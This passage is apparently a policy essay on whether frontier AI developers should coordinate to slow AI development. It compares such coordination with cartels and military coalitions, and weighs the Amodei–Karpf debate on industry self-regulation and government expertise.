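
Care is also harder to measure than vitamin sales. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Sinha notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Developers could likewise start with rules that an auditor can check, such as cutting off internet access during dangerous tests, before trying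 to limit the rate of progress.

A long-lasting agreement could still be a bad one. More than a third of the cartels took steps to keep competitors out, for example by refusing to license technology. A slowdown might last for years because developers had learned to trust one another, or because it protected their profits.

### Should developers start with liaison?

Liaison is a good first step when a warning helps everyone who receives it. Developers can all use news of a jailbreak, an attempted theft or a mistake by a shared testing company. They can start sharing these warnings quickly, without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

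Liaison works less well when a warning changes who is ahead. A developer could delay a rival's launch by exaggerating a flaw in the rival's model, so the rival would have reason to distrust the warning. The sender should therefore include evidence that the recipient can reproduce. A developer might also keep quiet about a flaw in its own model until after a big sale, and a voluntary arrangement cannot prevent this.

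The same contacts could also start discussing business. In a lawsuit that Levenstein and Suslow quote, customers accused Samsung of telling its memory-chip sales staff to share information about competitors under the motto "As You Give, So Shall You Receive". AI developers could reduce this risk by using security engineers as contacts and recording what they exchange.

Developers that start with liaison may not be able to move to a stronger authority in an emergency. Britain and France could appoint Foch as soon as their governments agreed, but developers might need months of legal work first.

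### Can participants keep reservations?

Developers should be able to limit what they contribute, for example by refusing to share customer data, as long as they state those limits in advance. Lake's account supports this, because it holds that authority can cover some matters and not others.

Reservations are more harmful when they limit which models the common rules cover. Suppose four developers agree to test every model for dangerous hacking ability, but one exempts a model it plans to release next month. Its rivals would lose customers if they waited to test their own models, so they would soon want exemptions too. A country that keeps its troops out of a dangerous region also shifts risk to its allies, but it does not usually gain a commercial advantage over them.

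A reservation should therefore not give a company a head start, and someone outside the company should decide whether it does. Developers could also try to make restraint less costly by paying for some of the lost sales of any company that a joint test forced to pause, much as the vitamin makers balanced their quotas. Compensation of this kind seems to have helped cartels last, but developers cannot safely copy it without government approval, because a court could see it as sharing out the market.

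### Should one developer take the lead?

The largest developer often has the most to gain from shared safety work, and may be willing to pay for most of it. That makes it a natural leader for a narrow task whose results everyone can check. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, for example, could check whether the flaws its model found in their software were real.

Leadership is much less suitable when the leader would judge its rivals' products or see their plans. Levenstein and Suslow note that a large company can enforce an agreement but is itself hard to discipline. In the insulated-pipe cartel, Løgstør, a smaller producer, refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. ABB reacted angrily, and prices in major markets fell by 20%. A leading AI developer could put similar pressure on a rival by withdrawing a testing tool that the rival relied on.

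AI developers compete for customers, which Foch and the British army did not. A joint body or a government agency is therefore better suited than a rival developer to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Expertise without authority

Government backing will not help much if officials cannot judge the evidence. Governments in a military coalition employ generals who understand the forces they lend, but most of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that build them.

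Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The officials who best understand how to test models often lack power over their release, and those who have that power often lack testing skills. CAISI, a testing centre, has more of this expertise than any other part of the US government, but it cannot license a model or stop a release.

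Politics has weakened CAISI further. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put a new executive order into effect. Governments that reject experts who have worked for developers will have few qualified people to choose from, while those that accept them have to manage conflicts of interest.

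The gap has exceptions. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the American national laboratories have run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons. These testers already had the necessary expertise in nuclear weapons, but no agency has had decades to build similar knowledge of how AI agents behave.

The gap also makes agreements between countries fragile. Diplomats and security officials led the American side of the 2024 talks with China in Geneva, without an institution that combined technical skill with authority over advanced models. The channel did not continue under the next administration. The Asia Society concludes that presidential support can open a channel, but that the process needs capable agencies to continue.

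Companies face a similar problem, since engineers find the evidence and executives decide what to do. Levenstein and Suslow found that executives in successful cartels often set policy while lower-level managers monitored it and negotiated regularly. Developers' engineers could compare test results every week and send serious disagreements to named executives, who would have to answer within a fixed time.

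### Do companies have the standing to set the pace?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's call for companies to slow down by arguing that the AI industry should not regulate itself. Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that it did not stop Amodei from preparing to take Anthropic public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

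Karpf thinks embedded evaluators would be less like bank supervisors than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to prevent fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earn far less to apply for those jobs eventually, which would give them a reason not to upset the company.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants the government to set the pace of AI development. He says that developers would slow themselves down if strictly enforced laws held them liable when their products hacked websites. Sinha agrees that liability is the right tool, but points out that it works only after the harm has happened. A company might also be unable to pay for a very large disaster, so liability would need to be combined with some checks before release.

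Even without conflicts of interest, a group of companies would have no public mandate to decide how soon everyone gets new medicines or how quickly AI changes their jobs. In a coalition of democracies, voters can at least remove a government that commits troops to a bad plan.

The best reply is that companies can act while lawmakers are still working. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that laws take time, so companies should set standards voluntarily "in parallel with the regulatory route". Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

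Before Amodei published his essay, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged developers to work together. In a letter of 4 September, they called coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). This weakens the charge that companies invented the idea to serve themselves.

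Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he accepts in his November essay that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He also does not want new laws to shield companies from lawsuits. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals.

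A company needs no public mandate to slow its own work in this way, but it has a much weaker claim to set the pace for others. The state lawmakers' letter does not settle that claim, because other elected leaders disagree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Representative Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei's second essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as Common Dreams reports.

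The reply to Karpf is therefore strongest for temporary measures that mainly bind the companies, such as rules for containing dangerous tests. It is weaker for a shared speed limit, which would also affect customers and smaller competitors. If lawmakers never acted, a limit that companies presented as temporary could become permanent without anyone voting for it.
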